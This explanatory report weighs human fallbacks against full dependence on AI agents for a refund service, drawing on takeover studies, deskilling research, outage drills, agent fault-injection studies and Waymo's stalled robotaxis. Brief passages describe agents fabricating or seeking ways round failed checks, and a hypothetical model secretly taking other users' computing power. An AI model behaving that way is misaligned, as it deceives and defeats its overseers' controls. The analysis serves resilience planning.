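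The four people on call can together settle 12 cases an hour, which covers the urgent cases but barely reduces the queue. If they work throughout a four-hour outage, they settle 48 cases, leaving 352 waiting instead of 400. The agents then clear the backlog in about seven hours instead of eight.

In practice, the four people start about two hours into an outage, so in a four-hour outage they settle only 24 cases and leave 376. When they start, 18 urgent cases are already waiting. They settle 12 cases an hour while nine new urgent ones arrive, so clearing the urgent backlog takes six hours, if the outage lasts that long. Later urgent customers generally wait no longer than the first, because the queue shrinks as soon as the four start work.

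This plan has little slack. If urgent cases arrive at random at an average of nine an hour, more than 12 arrive in about one hour out of eight. The four people can absorb an occasional busy hour, but if one is missing, the other three can handle exactly nine an hour, and any delay that builds up is likely to remain.

Long outages are a bigger problem because people have to sleep. If the four split a full day into two 12-hour shifts, only two work at a time, and they handle six cases an hour. The queue of urgent cases grows by three an hour and reaches 72 by the end of the day. Even if the people start at once, urgent customers who arrive after about the seventh hour wait longer than the four-hour tolerance. Keeping four people at work for 24 hours takes 12 people on eight-hour shifts. The service therefore needs either more people to call or another way to settle some urgent cases, such as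 its fixed rule for duplicate charges.

### Taking over a conversation from an agent

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied what happens when a person takes over from an AI agent halfway through a customer's enquiry. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 of 647 customer service workers on Taobao, its Chinese shopping site, to supervise an agent that handled standard enquiries. These supervisors still handled the more difficult enquiries from start to finish. The other 345 workers handled every chat themselves.

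Monitoring software passed a chat to the supervisor if the problem was beyond the agent or if the customer seemed frustrated. Supervisors could also step in earlier on their own judgement. The researchers compared 11,069 of the agent's chats with similar ones that people had handled from the start:

| What happened | Share of the agent's chats | Length of chat | Customers who came back within a week | Rating out of five |
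|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software reported a problem beyond the agent | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Software reported a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Nobody took over | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

Workers could rescue cases the AI agent couldn't solve, but they did much worse once the customer was upset. In those chats, they replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and made less effort to find a solution. Wang and colleagues suggest that the workers gave up because they saw little chance of saving the conversation. The software usually detected frustration late in a chat, while supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier and had better results.

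Alibaba assigned workers at random but could not randomize the reasons for a takeover. Frustrated customers may already have had harder problems, so the late takeover may not explain the whole difference.

For the refund service, the comparison suggests telling customers about an outage at once and taking over urgent cases before the wait makes customers angry. The staffing plan is also sensitive to how long cases take. The four people can keep up with nine urgent cases an hour as long as each takes less than 26 minutes and 40 seconds, a third more than the usual 20 minutes. If cases took 19% longer, the team could still handle about ten an hour, but if they took 41% longer, it would handle only 8.5 and fall behind. These figures are probably too pessimistic, because Alibaba's chat lengths include the time customers spent with the agent, so the people's own share of the work may have grown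 by less.

### Why people lose the skill they need

Alibaba's supervisors spent most of their time handling chats themselves, so they stayed in practice. The refund service's four people have other jobs and may not have settled a claim for months. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described this problem in factories and other plants where a machine controls the process and a human operator takes over when something goes wrong. The argument has four steps:

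1. Once the machine does the routine work, the operator stops practising. Manual skills decline without use, and people are slower to recall knowledge that they rarely need.
2. The operator has to take over when something unusual has happened, which takes more skill than the routine work did.
3. The operator also has to know the current state of the process. People who ran plants by hand sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it, but somebody called in an emergency has to act before building up that picture.
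4. Watching the machine does not solve the problem. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention on a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour.

Bainbridge adds that the first people to supervise an automated plant can rely on skills from years of running it by hand, but later generations will not have those skills. The most successful automated systems rarely need a person to step in, so they may need the greatest investment in training.

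Bainbridge supports the paper's argument with earlier studies of plant operators but does not measure how fast skills decline. Timing also matters less in refund work than in a chemical plant, where a badly timed correction can make the process less stable. Bainbridge recommends automatic shutdown where stopping is simple and cheap, unlike in an aircraft, which a person or system must keep flying. Most refund cases can wait in a queue, so the problem matters mainly for urgent ones.

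Bainbridge points out that written procedures cannot cover every situation, so the operator has to fill in the gaps. It makes little sense to train people only to follow instructions and then rely on their judgement. In a plan like the refund service's, a runbook can list the steps for opening a case and sending a payment, but the person following it still has to recognise a suspicious claim that matches none of the examples.

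Bainbridge objects to graceful degradation itself, arguing that automatic systems should fail obviously because a machine that compensates for a growing fault can hide it until the operator can no longer control the process. This objection applies to a service that quietly gets worse, but much less to a degraded mode that shows both staff and customers what has stopped working.

*Ironies of Generative AI* (2024) applies the argument to AI that writes text and code. It cites user studies in which programmers sometimes lost time with an AI assistant, and argues that automation often makes easy tasks easier and hard tasks harder. The same thing can happen at the refund service if the agents settle all the simple claims, because people are then left with the confusing ones and never get the easy practice that would prepare them.

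As a remedy, Bainbridge suggests letting operators control the process by hand for a short time in every shift. At the refund service, each of the four people could settle ten real claims a week. That would take each person just over three hours and cover 40 of the week's 16,800 cases. This practice follows the same principle as sending the second model a share of the daily traffic, and it would show whether people can still settle three cases an hour.

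### Doctors who went back to working without AI

The most direct measurements of skill loss after working with AI come from colonoscopy, an examination of the bowel with a camera. Doctors look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can help by marking suspicious spots on the screen.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021. After that, the software was active on some days but not others. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done without it in the three months after. All 19 doctors were experienced, with more than 2,000 colonoscopies each.

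| Examinations without AI | Number | With at least one adenoma found |
|---|---|---|
| Before the software arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| After it arrived | 648 | 22.4% |

The fall of six percentage points has an uncertainty range of 1.6 to 10.5 points. If patients in both periods were equally likely to have adenomas, doctors working without AI missed about one in five of the patients whose adenomas they would previously have found. According to *Scientific American*, the researchers think constant exposure to AI can make doctors less motivated and less focused.

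The study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to AI exposure, so other changes may have contributed to the decline. Science Media Centre Spain (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, who notes that the number of colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382 after the software arrived. The extra work alone might have left doctors tired or hurried, so that they found fewer adenomas. Patients in the second period were slightly younger, which would lower the detection rate, but more of them were men, which would raise it. The decline remained after statistical adjustment for age and sex. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change.

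*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no other study with direct evidence of this kind. A Norwegian trial has since had a different result. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. They counted the examinations in which the doctor found at least one polyp of five millimetres or more.

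| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group showed a significant change between the first and last phases. The less experienced doctors found more polyps with AI, but the trial could not show that they kept the improvement. Some of them did fewer than 30 examinations in the last phase, so the trial might have missed a modest change in either direction.

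Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may fade once people work without AI again. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with the software than without it, which suggests they never relied on it much. An outage is closer to the Polish situation, since people have to manage without a tool they used the day before. However, the Polish doctors still performed every examination themselves, while the refund service's staff do not handle every request themselves.

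### What happens when AI is taken away

Several studies have followed people who suddenly lost access to AI. Wu found that a third fewer traders released new programs on the day of an eight-hour disruption (uncertainty range 8% to 51%). Two days later the number was still about a third below normal. The day after that, it rose to 123% of normal, though that rise could be chance. The total over the four days was about 15% below normal, so the traders seem to have postponed much of the work and lost or further delayed the rest.

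Programs already running kept trading at 99% of their usual rate because they decide within milliseconds and cannot wait several seconds for a language model.

In the diary study *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!*, Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked ten heavy users of language models in South Korea to work without them for four days and write at least five diary entries a day. Some put tasks off until the study was over or dropped them. Others accepted lower standards, for example by sending a professor an email in imperfect English. Several had forgotten how long their work took without AI, and one had to change schedules or work overtime. Participants also reported that they understood their work more clearly and felt more strongly that it was their own.

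One participant had never done a coding task without ChatGPT and would not have joined the study if a coding assignment had been due that week. Oh and colleagues selected people who depended on AI, and six of the ten were students, so the study cannot show how common these problems are. It also relied on self-reports and did not measure participants' output.

A much larger test came in 2023, when Italy blocked ChatGPT for four weeks. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) compared software developers in Italy with those in France and Portugal, using the public activity of 88,022 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. During the ban, the Italian developers' output fell by 6.4% relative to the others, and their use of new programming languages fell by 8.4%. After the ban ended, activities such as reviewing other people's code and discussing problems rose by 9.6%.

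An earlier study of the same ban, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), compared only the four days before the ban with the four days after it began. Bonabi and colleagues report that it found no significant overall change in the quantity or quality of output, and that less experienced developers did better without ChatGPT. Their own study found the opposite for beginners, whose output depended most on ChatGPT. They argue that four days are too short, because software projects go through cycles of design, coding and testing. Some Italians could also have used other AI tools or hidden their location, but Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that this changed their results much.

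The most encouraging result comes from customer support. *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support workers, some of whom received an AI assistant that suggested replies. It helped them solve 15% more problems per hour on average. During outages, workers who had used the assistant for three months were still faster than before they had it, but those who had used it for only one month were not much faster.

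Workers who had followed many of the assistant's suggestions from the beginning became faster even during outages, while those who had often ignored them did not. This supports the idea that people learned from the assistant. But outages were rare, so the estimates are imprecise. For these periods, the researchers could also measure only how long chats lasted, not whether customers' problems were solved.

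### Why the results differ

The people in these studies had different roles while the AI was working, and they lost it for different lengths of time:

| Study | What people did while the AI worked | Time without AI | What the researchers measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu | Wrote trading programs, probably with AI help | Hours | Number of traders releasing programs |
| Oh and colleagues | Handed over parts of their work, sometimes whole tasks | Four working days | Diaries and interviews |
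| Bonabi and colleagues | Wrote code, with or without ChatGPT | Four weeks | Activity on GitHub |
| Brynjolfsson and colleagues | Wrote every reply, with suggestions | Minutes to hours | Length of chats |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Performed every examination | Alternate periods | Adenomas found |
| Pedersen and colleagues | Performed every examination | From the end of the AI phase | Larger polyps found |

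How well people can take over from an AI probably depends most on their role while it was working. The support workers read every complaint and chose every reply, so they learned a little from each suggestion. The diary participant had always left coding to ChatGPT and so hadn't learned from it in this way.

The length of the interruption also matters. A trader who loses a coding assistant for eight hours can release the program two or three days later, so output falls sharply that day but less over the week. If the interruption lasts four weeks, people have to finish their work some other way. Customers who urgently need refunds cannot wait in either case, and a delay that barely shows in a monthly total could still leave somebody without rent money.

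The averages also cover different groups. The 6.4% for Italy includes developers who never used ChatGPT, so the effect on regular users was probably larger. *AI and jobs*, a review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found that AI raised productivity by 20–60% in controlled trials and 15–30% in field experiments, and generally by less in natural experiments such as the ban. The age of the evidence is another reason for caution, because developers in 2023 used much weaker models and could hand over less of their work than they can now.

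### Staff who have never done the job

None of these studies tested people who had to take over a job they had never done. The doctors had performed colonoscopies for years, the support workers had answered customers themselves, and nobody had to replace the trading programs that kept running. In an agent-only company, the person on call may have approved refunds or watched charts but never settled a claim from start to finish.

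The records of new support workers give a rough idea of how slow such a person might be. In the study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, workers without the assistant began at about 1.8 solved problems an hour, 72% of the roughly 2.5 they reached after eight to ten months. If the same ratio held at the refund service, a beginner would handle about 2.2 cases an hour, and four beginners would handle slightly fewer than the nine urgent cases that arrive. The support workers also had experienced colleagues, but the first people to take over from agents might not.

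| Cases per person per hour | Handled by four people in an hour | Urgent cases waiting after four hours | People needed for all 100 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 12 | None | 34 |
| 2 | 8 | 4 | 50 |
| 1 | 4 | 20 | 100 |

The table assumes that the people start immediately and decide as well as trained staff. Beginners will probably also make more mistakes, and during an outage there may be nobody experienced enough to notice them.

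The company can measure speed and mistakes before an emergency. It could give each new person 30 past claims with the agents' decisions hidden, time the work, and have an experienced person review the answers. At two claims an hour, this would take 15 hours per person. If nobody in the company has that experience, it could hire somebody who has settled refunds elsewhere to review the answers and help write the runbook. The new people should then handle a few live claims every week, because a test passed in January is a poor predictor of how well they will work in November.

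## Testing the failure plan

The rest of the plan goes out of date just as people's skills do. Passwords expire, providers lower their rate limits, and the manager whose number is in the runbook leaves the company. A company can find such problems before a real outage by causing a fault on purpose (fault injection) or by having staff practise their response in a drill.

AWS recommends a quarterly tabletop exercise in which operators walk through the runbook without carrying it out. This catches outdated references and missing steps. Twice a year, operators should carry out the manual procedures in a copy of the system that customers don't use.

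The first test should run on a copy of the service, but a copy has its own logins, rate limits and data, so the company eventually has to test the live service. This is fairly safe for the refund service because most of its customers can wait a day. The company should decide beforehand when to abandon a test, for example as soon as an urgent case has waited two hours or a customer has received two payments.

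### Four tests and what counts as a pass

| What to measure | Provider blocked for two hours | Main model removed for a day | Wrong decisions planted | Staff settle the urgent cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | 1 minute | 1 minute | 4 hours | Not measured |
| Time to switch | Urgent cases reach the second model within 2 minutes | All cases go to the second model within 1 hour | Payments on hold 10 minutes after the alarm | First case open within 1 hour |
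| Cases lost or paid twice | None | None | None | None |
| Wrong decisions | Too few cases to judge | At most 5 in a sample of 100 | Not measured | At most 2 in 45 |
| Time to clear the backlog | 4 hours | 2 hours | Held payments sent within 1 hour | No urgent case waiting at the end |

**Blocking the provider.** On a busy weekday, an engineer sets the gateway to refuse every request to the main provider for two hours. About 200 cases arrive in that time. The 18 urgent ones go to the second model and the other 182 wait in the queue. Once the block ends, the agents should handle 150 cases an hour while about 100 new ones arrive, so they should clear the queue in 182 ÷ 50 = 3.6 hours. If they took six hours, their real capacity would be about 130 cases an hour, and every recovery time in the plan would be too short.

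A refused connection is the easiest outage to detect because the error is immediate. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) describes software that creates less obvious faults by returning a timeout, a rate-limit error or an incomplete answer for a set share of tool calls, chosen at random (20% in the experiments). The refund service could make 30% of its model requests fail in the same way for 20 minutes. That is too few to trip a circuit breaker that counts only failed requests. To pass the test, the breaker must still open, and close only once, after the errors stop.

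The engineer should also crash the company's own server just after it sends a payment for an invented claim. After the server restarts, the payment company's list should show only one payment for that claim.

Another test removes a model for a day. The gateway returns the 404 error that a retired model would give, and the second model handles all 2,400 of the day's cases. The provider's usage record should show no requests to the old model after the switch. Any that do appear came from software that bypasses the gateway and would break on the real retirement date.

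If the main model gets 1% of cases wrong and the second model 3%, the test causes about 43 extra wrong decisions, because the second model receives 2,160 more cases than on an ordinary day. The outage is simulated, so the main model can decide the same cases the next day with payments disabled, and staff can correct any wrong refusals they find where the two models disagree. Staff should also review 100 decisions chosen at random, which takes about 33 hours. If the limit is five mistakes in those 100 decisions, a model that is wrong 3% of the time passes about 92% of tests, and one that is wrong 10% of the time passes about 6%.

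**Planting wrong decisions.** The company needs two versions of this test. In the first, an engineer inserts a single payment request that matches no order. The code should reject it before any money moves and notify one of the trained people within a minute.

The second version tests the slower alarms. Engineers submit ten invented claims an hour that the agents ought to refuse, change each refusal to an approval, and send the money to an account the company owns. They use many claims because people who read a few decisions a day would nearly always miss one plausible mistake among 2,400 cases. Over four hours, approvals should rise to about 280, so an alarm set at 260 will go off by then about 98% of the time. One manager should know the date and keep a list of the invented claims, but the people on duty should not know. Finding a real fault in four hours instead of two days would leave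 400 cases to check instead of 4,800.

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measures separately whether the agent notices the fault, changes its plan, recovers, and repeats calls. It compares each recovery with what the same model achieves without a fault, and allows for the difference between two fault-free runs. Tests of the refund service need the same allowance. If its agents change their decision in 2% of cases when run a second time without a fault, a 2% change during a test is no evidence of harm.

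**Running real cases without the agents.** On an ordinary afternoon, a manager calls in the four people without warning and stops sending urgent cases to the agents. The four have an hour to start and then work for four hours. Over those five hours, 45 urgent cases arrive. The team can settle 48 in its four hours of work, so none should be waiting at the end. A team that starts half an hour late would settle only 42 and leave three waiting.

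The agents can decide the same 45 cases with payments disabled, so an experienced person has to review only the disagreements and a few of the other cases. A team that makes no mistakes in 45 cases could still have a true error rate of 6% or 7%, so it makes sense to combine the results of several drills before judging the team's accuracy.

### What agents do when their tools fail

The tests so far concern the model, but an agent can also lose a tool. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, using agents that reach their tools through a common standard called the Model Context Protocol (MCP). The program they placed between the agent and its tools could return an error, corrupt a tool's answer, delay it by 30 seconds or never reply.

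A language model classified 57,240 discussion threads from 1,774 public MCP software projects to help choose a realistic mix of faults. Most of the reported failures were explicit errors, and 91% of the faults in the resulting mix were permanent, meaning every later call failed too.

The experiment tested two open models from OpenAI (20 billion and 120 billion parameters) with three agent frameworks on 25 tasks, under three conditions: no added program, the program without faults, and the program with faults. Three repetitions of each combination gave 1,350 runs. Another model scored the answers from 0 to 10.

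| Result | Without faults | With faults |
|---|---|---|
| Average task score | 8.08 | 3.23 |
| Runs completed, smaller model | 99.1% | 95.6% |
| Runs completed, larger model | 96.9% | 91.1% |

The score fell by 60%, although agents still completed about 93% of the runs. A company that counted completed cases would have seen a small dip. The fall in the score somewhat overstates the harm for a product like the refund service, because the scoring also penalised agents that did the right thing. For example, one agent scored zero after it told the user that its map search was unavailable and offered to try another way. A refund agent that cannot look up an order should stop in much the same way.

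**The larger model showed no clear advantage in fault tolerance.** The data show no sign that it kept a greater share of its normal score than the smaller one (p = 0.96). It completed fewer runs, but that gap could be chance, and about half of it was present without faults. When it completed a run with faults, its answers scored slightly higher, 3.68 against 3.26. The estimate is too imprecise to rule out a modest benefit from size, and both models belong to one family and are far weaker than the best models of late 2026. The choice of framework may matter more, since agents built with LangChain lost nearly a point less than the others, but the evidence for that is also thin.

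**Agents treated lasting faults as temporary.** In the written reasoning they examined, Iannillo and colleagues found no agent that worked out whether a fault was permanent. An agent that was refused access typically suspected a mistake in its own request, then changed a detail and tried again or turned to a similar tool. One agent wrote that it could probably stop, but kept trying until it ran out of turns.

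After a failed call, agents switched to a different tool 57% of the time, gave up on tools and answered 22% of the time, and called the same tool again only 21% of the time. Long loops were rare. In 38 runs an agent called the same broken tool at least three times in a row, and the longest chain had 12 retries. Switching tools can be sensible even when the agent has not understood the fault. The study contains almost no brief faults (nine of the 1,905 that the program produced were temporary or intermittent), so its results apply better to an expired login or a withdrawn tool than to a ten-minute outage.

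Together, the results are a good reason not to leave recovery to the agent. Ordinary code can count failures across all open cases, while each agent sees only its own. If the order lookup fails in ten cases at once, the code can remove the tool, put those cases on hold and alert a person. Otherwise each agent has to guess what is wrong, and some may look for a way to pay without the lookup.

Asking the agent to review its own mistakes doesn't seem to be enough. *ReliabilityBench* compared a plain agent with one that reviews its failed attempts, and *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) reports that the self-reviewing agent did worse when faults and reworded tasks were combined. That comparison used older models and only two trials per setting. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* proposes a separate monitor that bases recovery decisions on what the tools actually returned.

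A company will probably have to build such a monitor itself. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) notes that recovery is currently left to software on the agent's side. Gateways can intercept tool calls, but their documented uses are security and format conversion. The refund service can then test its monitor by running 300 past cases with the order lookup broken and payments disabled. The monitor passes if no agent requests a payment and every case ends up on hold.

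### How a test can mislead

A test at three in the morning is convenient but proves little about capacity. If only 50 cases an hour arrive at night, the agents send 7.5 requests a minute, which a backup limited to 15 a minute can easily handle. During the day, the same backup would have no spare capacity. The company should run at least one test a year during its busiest hours.

Blocking one provider's address also leaves everything around it running. If both models use the same cloud region, or the gateway fetches both passwords from one login service, the switch will work in every such test but fail when the shared part goes down. In *Frontier and agentic AI*, a paper from Dubai's financial regulator (DFSA), Bryan Zhang of the Cambridge Digital Innovation and Regulation Initiative warns that a firm with many suppliers may not notice that they all depend on the same servers, AI models or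 login systems. The refund service could disable the shared login in a copy of the system and check whether either model still responds.

Companies tend to choose their best people for a drill, partly so that it goes smoothly. The manager should instead call whoever is on the rota, and sometimes leave one person out. Three people can only keep pace with new urgent cases, so the nine cases that arrive before they start would still be waiting at the end. The drill would fail the standard in the table, but the company would learn how much it depends on full attendance.

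Many tests end when the backup takes over, before anyone tries returning to normal. For the refund service, a test with a two-hour block should therefore last about six hours, ending only when the queue is empty and the payment company's list matches the claims. Zhang similarly argues that recovery requires confidence in the data and transaction records as well as a running service.

Tabletop exercises can also be too easy. In *Regulator warns against 'happy endings' for op risk wargames*, US regulator Rinku Sinha complains that many "always have a nice happy ending". One remedy is to write down the thresholds for passing beforehand and add a complication halfway through, such as the second provider failing while the queue is still full.

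### Exercises by banks and regulators

Financial firms hold the largest published exercises of this kind, but none from 2025 or 2026 appears to have tested the loss of an AI model provider. The closest ones concern cloud computing. FS-ISAC (2024), a group through which financial firms share threat information, announced a half-day tabletop exercise for 3 November 2025 on a disruption at a third-party cloud provider. According to Business Quarter's *Bank plans frontier AI stress test* (2026), a British group of firms and authorities simulated the disruption of a global cloud provider in October 2026.

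The Bank of England's 2026 *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)*, which began in April, explores the failure of a cloud provider and other third parties. Participation is voluntary, and the Bank plans to publish its findings in summer 2027. A cloud outage can make a model unavailable, but only until the provider repairs the fault, so a bank could pass such a test without a plan for losing a model permanently.

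When AI appears in these exercises, it is mostly as a weapon. SIFMA, a trade association for the US securities industry, ran the Quantum Dawn VIII exercise with nearly 1,000 participants from more than 100 institutions. The scenario combined a hurricane, a cut transatlantic cable, a market infrastructure outage and a cyberattack, all at once. SIFMA's *Cybersecurity Exercise* lists AI among the topics as a tool for attackers and defenders. *G7 to war-game AI cyberattacks on banks as regulators sound systemic alarm* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the G7's finance ministers have approved tabletop exercises on AI cyberattacks.

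British regulators may come closer in 2027 to testing how firms cope when an AI model becomes unavailable. Members of Parliament had called for AI-specific stress tests, and Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* that the Bank was working AI scenarios into its cyber and operational tests. Business Quarter reports that the 2027 stress test will include a scenario about the most capable AI models and how firms restore affected services. The authorities also planned an exercise for December 2026 on how they would coordinate during several AI-related incidents at once. Both seem to focus mainly on cyberattacks, so they may not cover an ordinary outage or the retirement of a model.

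Bankers at the event where Sinha spoke wanted their suppliers to take part in crisis exercises too. If the refund service settles claims for a bank, it may have to take part in an exercise, and it would be much better prepared with a year of its own test results.

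## Choosing between a human fallback and full dependence

Drills, weekly practice and standby pay cost the refund service money every year, even in years when nobody has to take over from the agents. The company could spend that money on something else and accept that urgent customers will sometimes wait until a model is available again.

### The case for keeping people

The best reason to keep people who can do the work is that models might be withdrawn for a long time. A second provider and a queue can handle most interruptions of a few hours. But if every usable model disappeared for a month, 216 urgent customers a day would get no answer, and a company that had never trained anyone would have to start hiring during the emergency.

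Two hypothetical scenarios from O'Brien and colleagues suggest how models from several providers could become unavailable at once. In the first, a model secretly takes computing power from other users' requests, and its developer then presses the rest of the industry to deny internet access to any model that took more than 70% as much computing power to train as that one. In the second, attackers use a leaked model to break the safeguards on a competitor's model, which leads to emergency meetings about whether to withdraw other models or return to weaker versions. Nothing this broad has happened so far. The US order of June 2026 covered only two models from one company.

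The company must also answer to customers with urgent claims, who can't take those claims elsewhere. A bank in the same position would also have to answer to its regulator.

A human fallback also gives the company some bargaining power. If a provider doubles its price or threatens to end the contract, a company that can still handle its urgent cases has more time to negotiate. For the refund service this advantage is small, since almost 2,200 ordinary cases a day would still pile up. A second provider that already handles live cases would give it much more bargaining power.

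### Why dependence makes it harder to switch an agent off

People who can take over also make it cheaper to stop an agent that may be misbehaving. In the earlier example, a stop cost $500 an hour and a real fault $4,000 an hour, so the company should stop the agent once the probability of a fault passed 12.5%. If a stop cost $2,000 an hour because nobody could settle the urgent cases, the company would, by the same rule, let the agent run until that probability reached 50% (2,000 ÷ 4,000).

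O'Brien and colleagues describe the same problem on the developer's side. As more customers adopt a model and use it for more sensitive work, the developer faces more pressure from customers, shareholders and possibly regulators not to restrict it. They contrast this with two early withdrawals. Microsoft shut down its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta withdrew its science model Galactica after three days because it made things up. Neither had been available long enough for many products to depend on it.

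The argument is plausible, but two quick withdrawals can't show that a developer would hesitate to withdraw a widely used model. A fair test would need a developer that had to decide for itself whether to withdraw a model that thousands of products relied on.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues more broadly that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human labour. If AI replaces that labour, that safeguard weakens, and voting and consumer choice may lose influence too. This can happen without any AI system seizing power. Companies that keep strict human oversight become slower and more expensive than their competitors, and eventually they give it up or lose their customers.

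The "anticipatory disinvestment" that Kulveit and colleagues describe applies directly to a human fallback. Once people expect AI to take over a task, companies stop training staff for it and individuals stop learning it, even before the AI is good enough. This makes the switch to AI more likely. If every company that settles refunds dismissed its last trained staff, each would save money, but none could hire experienced replacements during a long withdrawal.

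The paper offers reasoning and historical parallels but doesn't measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of this scenario and a similar one, points out that such accounts assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Even if Kulveit and colleagues are right, one refund service makes almost no difference to the overall process. Their argument therefore supports a rule that binds all companies more than it supports any single company paying for staff its competitors don't have.

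### The case for full dependence

One argument against a human fallback is that it may work poorly when it is needed. AWS's warning about rarely used fallbacks applies to people too, because skills fade, logins expire, and a procedure used once a year will probably contain mistakes. Each person on call also needs a login that can send payments, which thieves could misuse at any time.

A human fallback may also save little time compared with waiting for the model to return. The four people at the refund service start about two hours into an outage. An average outage lasts 2.8 hours, so they have 48 minutes, enough to finish eight cases. When the model returns, the agents clear the other 17 urgent cases in about seven minutes. The eight customers therefore get an answer at most about half an hour sooner than if they had waited for the agents.

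Some other technologies replaced manual operation with a safe way to stop. Lifts once had attendants who worked the controls, but now a failsafe system acts automatically if the power fails. A nuclear plant's protection system can likewise shut down the reactor without waiting for an operator. O'Brien and colleagues use both examples to argue for automatic responses to fast failures, which is a narrower claim than saying people aren't needed. Reactors still have operators, and people can use the stairs when a lift stops.

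The refund service can stop safely in the same limited sense. Holding payments protects its money, but a customer who needs a refund to pay the rent has no other way to get it while the service is stopped.

### Robotaxis in a power cut

Waymo's taxis have no drivers, so passengers depend completely on the software and the small group of remote staff who back it up. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, nearly a third of the local utility's customers there, according to Fortune (2025). Traffic lights went dark across the city.

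Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains what went wrong. The cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a person that it is safe to go. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many cars requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some cars sat in traffic waiting for a reply.

*San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (ABC7 News) reports that city officials used Waymo's data to count nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority describes more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis. But *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026) puts the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars, so many of them probably stopped more than once.

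The stalled cars also harmed people who had never booked a ride. SFCTA reports in its summary of a city hearing on 2 March 2026 that the cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters responding to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. Crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. City dispatchers called Waymo's line for emergency services 31 times, and one caller was on hold for 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*.

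Waymo had a human fallback, but it was far too small for a fault that affected the whole fleet. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the company has about 70 remote assistants, in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines. If all of them had been on duty and working only on San Francisco, each would have had 11 to 14 cars. The real number was probably higher, since Waymo also operates in other cities, but the company would not give the ratio at the hearing. Few cars normally need help at the same moment, but hundreds did during the power cut. A model outage similarly creates work for people in every open refund case at once.

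Stopping wasn't safe either. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith writes that a car arguably doesn't meet the standard for handling its own failures if it pauses in an active traffic lane where a human driver would not. He also notes that poor systems for sorting and assigning requests can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

Smith also notes that if the power cut had taken down all wireless links, no number of remote staff could have helped. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage did knock out cellular networks, although Waymo blames only the backlog. The refund service should likewise check whether its four people could still reach the case page if the company's cloud service failed.

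Waymo's weak fallback put part of the burden on the city. Gioino quotes Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of San Francisco's emergency department, as saying that police and firefighters were "becoming a default roadside assistance for these vehicles". A refund service with no human path could similarly shift work to banks, because customers who got no answer would probably dispute the charge with their bank.

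During the outage, Waymo eventually paused its service, told cars to pull over and park, and brought them back to its depots in waves. Afterwards, it responded mainly by making its cars less dependent on people. It began giving the cars information about power cuts so they could cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised better emergency procedures, and by the time of the hearing it had increased training for its hotline staff.

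Similar failures followed in 2026. On 31 March, at least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped in the road in Wuhan. Police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026), and Gioino reports that some passengers could not get out for up to two hours. A few weeks later, China stopped issuing new permits for autonomous vehicles. On 4 July, dozens of Waymo cars stalled in traffic after a fireworks show in San Francisco, and crews had to tow several that ran out of battery (Popa, *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4*, 2026).

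By November, Waymo was suspending service earlier. It suspended its Bay Area service on 18 November during heavy rain and flooding (CBS News, *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding*, 2026), but several cars had already got stuck on flooded streets and caused traffic jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026). Five days later, the company paused rides before the next storm arrived (ABC News, *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area*, 2026).

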